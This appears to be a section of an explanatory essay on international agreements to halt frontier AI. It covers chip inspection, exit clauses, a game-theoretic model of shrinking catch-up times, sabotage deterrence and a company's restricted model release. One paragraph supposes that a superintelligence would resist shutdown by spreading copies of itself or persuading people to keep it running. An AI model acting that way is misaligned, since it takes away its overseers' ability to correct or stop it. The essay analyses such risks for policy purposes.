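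Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Inspectors would monitor them with cameras and power meters, and check some declared computations by rerunning them. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

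Limits on chips would soon fail if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of such progress, they could achieve the same result with a ninth of the computation, in about 81 days. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is more practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But inspectors would have much more trouble finding a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

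Scher and colleagues considered scrapping AI chips and the industry that makes them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild that industry, while a country that kept its chips might break out quickly. They chose to keep the chips because existing models are economically valuable, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time. The coalition could also cap annual chip production so that no country could build up spare capacity and then leave.

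Gathering the chips in known places would also make them easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the treaty. Designers of virtual nuclear arsenals try to avoid this vulnerability, because the ability to rebuild deters only if it can survive an attack. It is an advantage for Scher and colleagues, who don't want anyone to answer a violation by building another superintelligence. But each member would also be giving its rivals a list of targets in an industry on which its economy may depend.

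The draft, written for the AI of 2025, says that the models of that August could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once models could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control what existing models do, which is harder to check. That point is now closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as crucial and says that AI may already be starting to speed up its own development.

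### How a halt would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

A good condition for relaxing an AI halt would track the danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and have worked before. Finke finds no candidate that meets all four criteria. Everyone can verify a fixed date, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that the danger has passed, because restricted models might be safe when stronger ones are not. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause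 an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its judgement.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. In extraordinary circumstances, a government could leave sooner by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The delay would give researchers time to find out what a safe restart requires. But because an extension needs agreement, a government that wanted to resume could wait five years and then refuse every proposal.

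### The shrinking catch-up time

A halt may not hold for five years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

In a simplified version, suppose the gap is 100 units. The follower at first covers 13.3 units a month through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed it would draw level with a leader that had stopped in six months. But once the gap has halved, diffusion supplies only about 6.6 units a month, and near the end it supplies almost nothing. If the speed of the follower's own research is constant,

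catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. With these numbers the catch-up time is about twelve months, twice the original lead.

If both countries halt and the follower later resumes in secret, it has the same gap to close whenever it starts, but its research is faster the later it starts. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the halt and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. The full model gives a catch-up time of 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the halt, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The same equations give about one month after five years. Lead times therefore shrink even while both countries comply, unlike in the timing model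 for nuclear races, where they stay the same until a country starts to rebuild.

The leading country needs time to discover that the other is cheating and to resume its own work. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 units if both keep to the halt, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Suppose monitors catch a secret programme in time with probability p, and both countries then race. The expected payoff from cheating is 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which is no better than the 2.5 from complying if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

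If monitors have half as long to reach that 32%, they must work twice as fast, and each country's costs rise in proportion. Before paying for monitoring, each country gains 1.5 units more from the halt than from a race.

| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
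| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. The values and costs are invented, so Gan does not offer this as a forecast. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering cheating, the limit falls to 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two would never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

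The shrinking catch-up time is a more reliable result than the date, although it depends on computing power continuing to grow. The catch-up time also measures only when the follower passes the halted leader. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits until the scheduled restart at 36 months and has been overtaken by then, but it still reaches the most advanced level first. A cheater in the model therefore gains much only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

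A 32% chance of being caught is also a weak safeguard. It makes cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates like those in the model, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the halt, monitors would have to work about six times as hard. This would cost each country 5.2 units, more than three times what the halt is worth to it in the model. Governments that believed a single success could be final would have to value the halt much more highly than those in Gan's model do to justify that cost.

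### Why AI latency grows while nuclear skills decay

American skill at making plutonium cores and Fogbank decayed because the plants had no other customers to keep them open. During a halt, companies would still earn money from AI chips and have reason to buy more, and their engineers would stay in practice by working on permitted models. Much of an AI developer's method is code, which an engineer can copy exactly and run years later.

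Some of the knowledge could still fade. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. If those people spent ten years on other work, they might lose some of the judgement that never got into the code. AI chips also typically last only a few years.

A treaty could therefore make breakout time shorten more slowly, or even lengthen it. In Gan's model, the catch-up time stops falling if the follower's research capacity stops growing. The draft treaty would restrict research and also allow a cap on chip production, but the cap would have to be tight enough to affect ordinary users of AI too. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but even without a cap, companies might invest less in it if a halt made new models unavailable.

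### Deterrence by sabotage

In Gan's model, if one country cheats, the other punishes it by resuming development too. This is close to weaponless deterrence, and it works only if the other country would rather race than wait while the cheater advances. Gan also ran the model with the much higher risks in the scenario that inspired it, where a race from the start of the halt has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to resume is not credible. Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. With these higher risks and the original monitoring cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

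In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different punishment. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country control of superintelligence. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb it. Each government would hold back because it expected its project to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think a rough form of it already exists.

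AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that governments may not know when to act. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but progress can also come from new algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it, and they would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. Spying could also increase tension, because an agent who steals enough to judge a rival's progress may have stolen enough to copy it.

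False alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose an intelligence service watches 100 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. It has a 90% chance of recognising the real bid and a 5% chance of mistaking any given ordinary project for one. It can then expect 0.9 correct alarms and 4.95 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. If it attacks only when it is more certain, it is more likely to miss the real bid.

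Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. They want rivals to open their projects to one another and to separate dangerous work from ordinary services. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project and report only whether it complies. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. AI Frontiers replies that such inspectors don't exist yet, but accepts the general idea as a starting point and recommends tracking algorithms, data, talent and energy as well as chips.

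Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be carried out. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to start a war over apparently harmless research, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, but by then it might be too late for an attack to work.

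Sabotage looks more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Under the draft treaty, almost any very large training run would be a violation whatever its purpose, just as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. An attacker would therefore have less need to guess what a run was for, and fewer governments would take the victim's side.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

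The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. For a country that lost access to both, rebuilding its chip industry would be at least as hard as rebuilding a plutonium plant.

Weights are harder to control because they are computer files. Unlike a dismantled warhead, a deleted model may still exist as another copy, and no inspector can prove that it doesn't. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief then needs only enough chips to run the model, not to train it. Breakout time is therefore a useful measure for systems that nobody has built, but a long breakout time offers little protection against the theft of one that exists. Many models don't even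 need to be stolen, because their developers have already published the weights.

AI latency is also mostly a by-product of civilian business, like the nuclear capabilities that Ford calls Tier Two. Keeping it therefore takes little extra effort, but giving it up would harm that business. Because large data centres have civilian uses, having one is poor evidence of what its owner intends.

There is also no agreed amount of computation at which AI becomes dangerous. The IAEA can set "significant quantities" of nuclear material because physicists know roughly how much a bomb requires. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they limit the number of training operations instead. Rendall and colleagues add that even tests of finished models are imprecise and often wrong.

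The most important difference is that a superintelligence, unlike a stored warhead, might act by itself. An AI system with almost any aim would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to keep it running. Rebuilding a nuclear weapon and using it are separate decisions, and diplomats can work in the time between them. But if a superintelligence's makers could not control it, people might not get to make another decision after finishing it.

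Experts disagree about how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence, and the answer determines which parts of nuclear strategy apply. If developers can control it, the main danger is that one country gets it first, and a rival's ability to catch up quickly is a deterrent. If they can't, a rival that catches up has created a second uncontrolled system. The case for a halt would then resemble the case for never making mirror bacteria, except that AI developers would be giving up far larger benefits.

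### Keys to one another's chips

Governments could also put computing power under shared custody. Finke describes proposals in which members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member can stop development by withholding its key. This is the strictest form of split authorization. Finke hopes for such a system but doesn't rely on it, and plans for an agreement that governments would keep mainly out of concern for their reputations.

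The draft treaty includes a milder version, in which the leading members could remotely disable chips if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, so people would have to do the inspecting at first. A remote switch would enforce a halt much faster than inspectors could, but it would also let one government shut down another's hospitals, banks or army in an unrelated dispute. Countries would probably insist on exempting some chips, and a violator would then try to use those.

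Sharing custody of weights would be less secure. The parties could encrypt a model and divide the key so that none of them could run it alone, but this would fail if one of them kept an unencrypted copy.

A joint development project would go further. Scher and colleagues mention an internationally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, it would remove much of the reason to race. Finke warns that a joint project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become more powerful than any of its members.

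### Restraint by one company

AI companies have so far held back individual products instead of halting development together. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack computers. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others gained the same ability. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

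This restriction was more like keeping a weapon under guard than leaving it unbuilt. Anthropic had already trained the model and was running it, so there was no lead time. Only the company's own decision kept the public from using it, and no outside body had to approve the change in June.

It still shows that a company can give up some sales for a time to let defenders prepare, and that it can widen access in steps as long as it keeps the weights to itself. It is harder to say how much the delay achieved. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If so, a company that held back such a model could expect others to match it within months.

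A company would find it harder to halt development alone than to delay a release, because its competitors would keep training better models. Scher and colleagues think that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan's follower takes twelve months, because it learns more slowly as it runs out of things to copy. A single company would probably have less time than either estimate, since its closest rivals may be in the same country. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.
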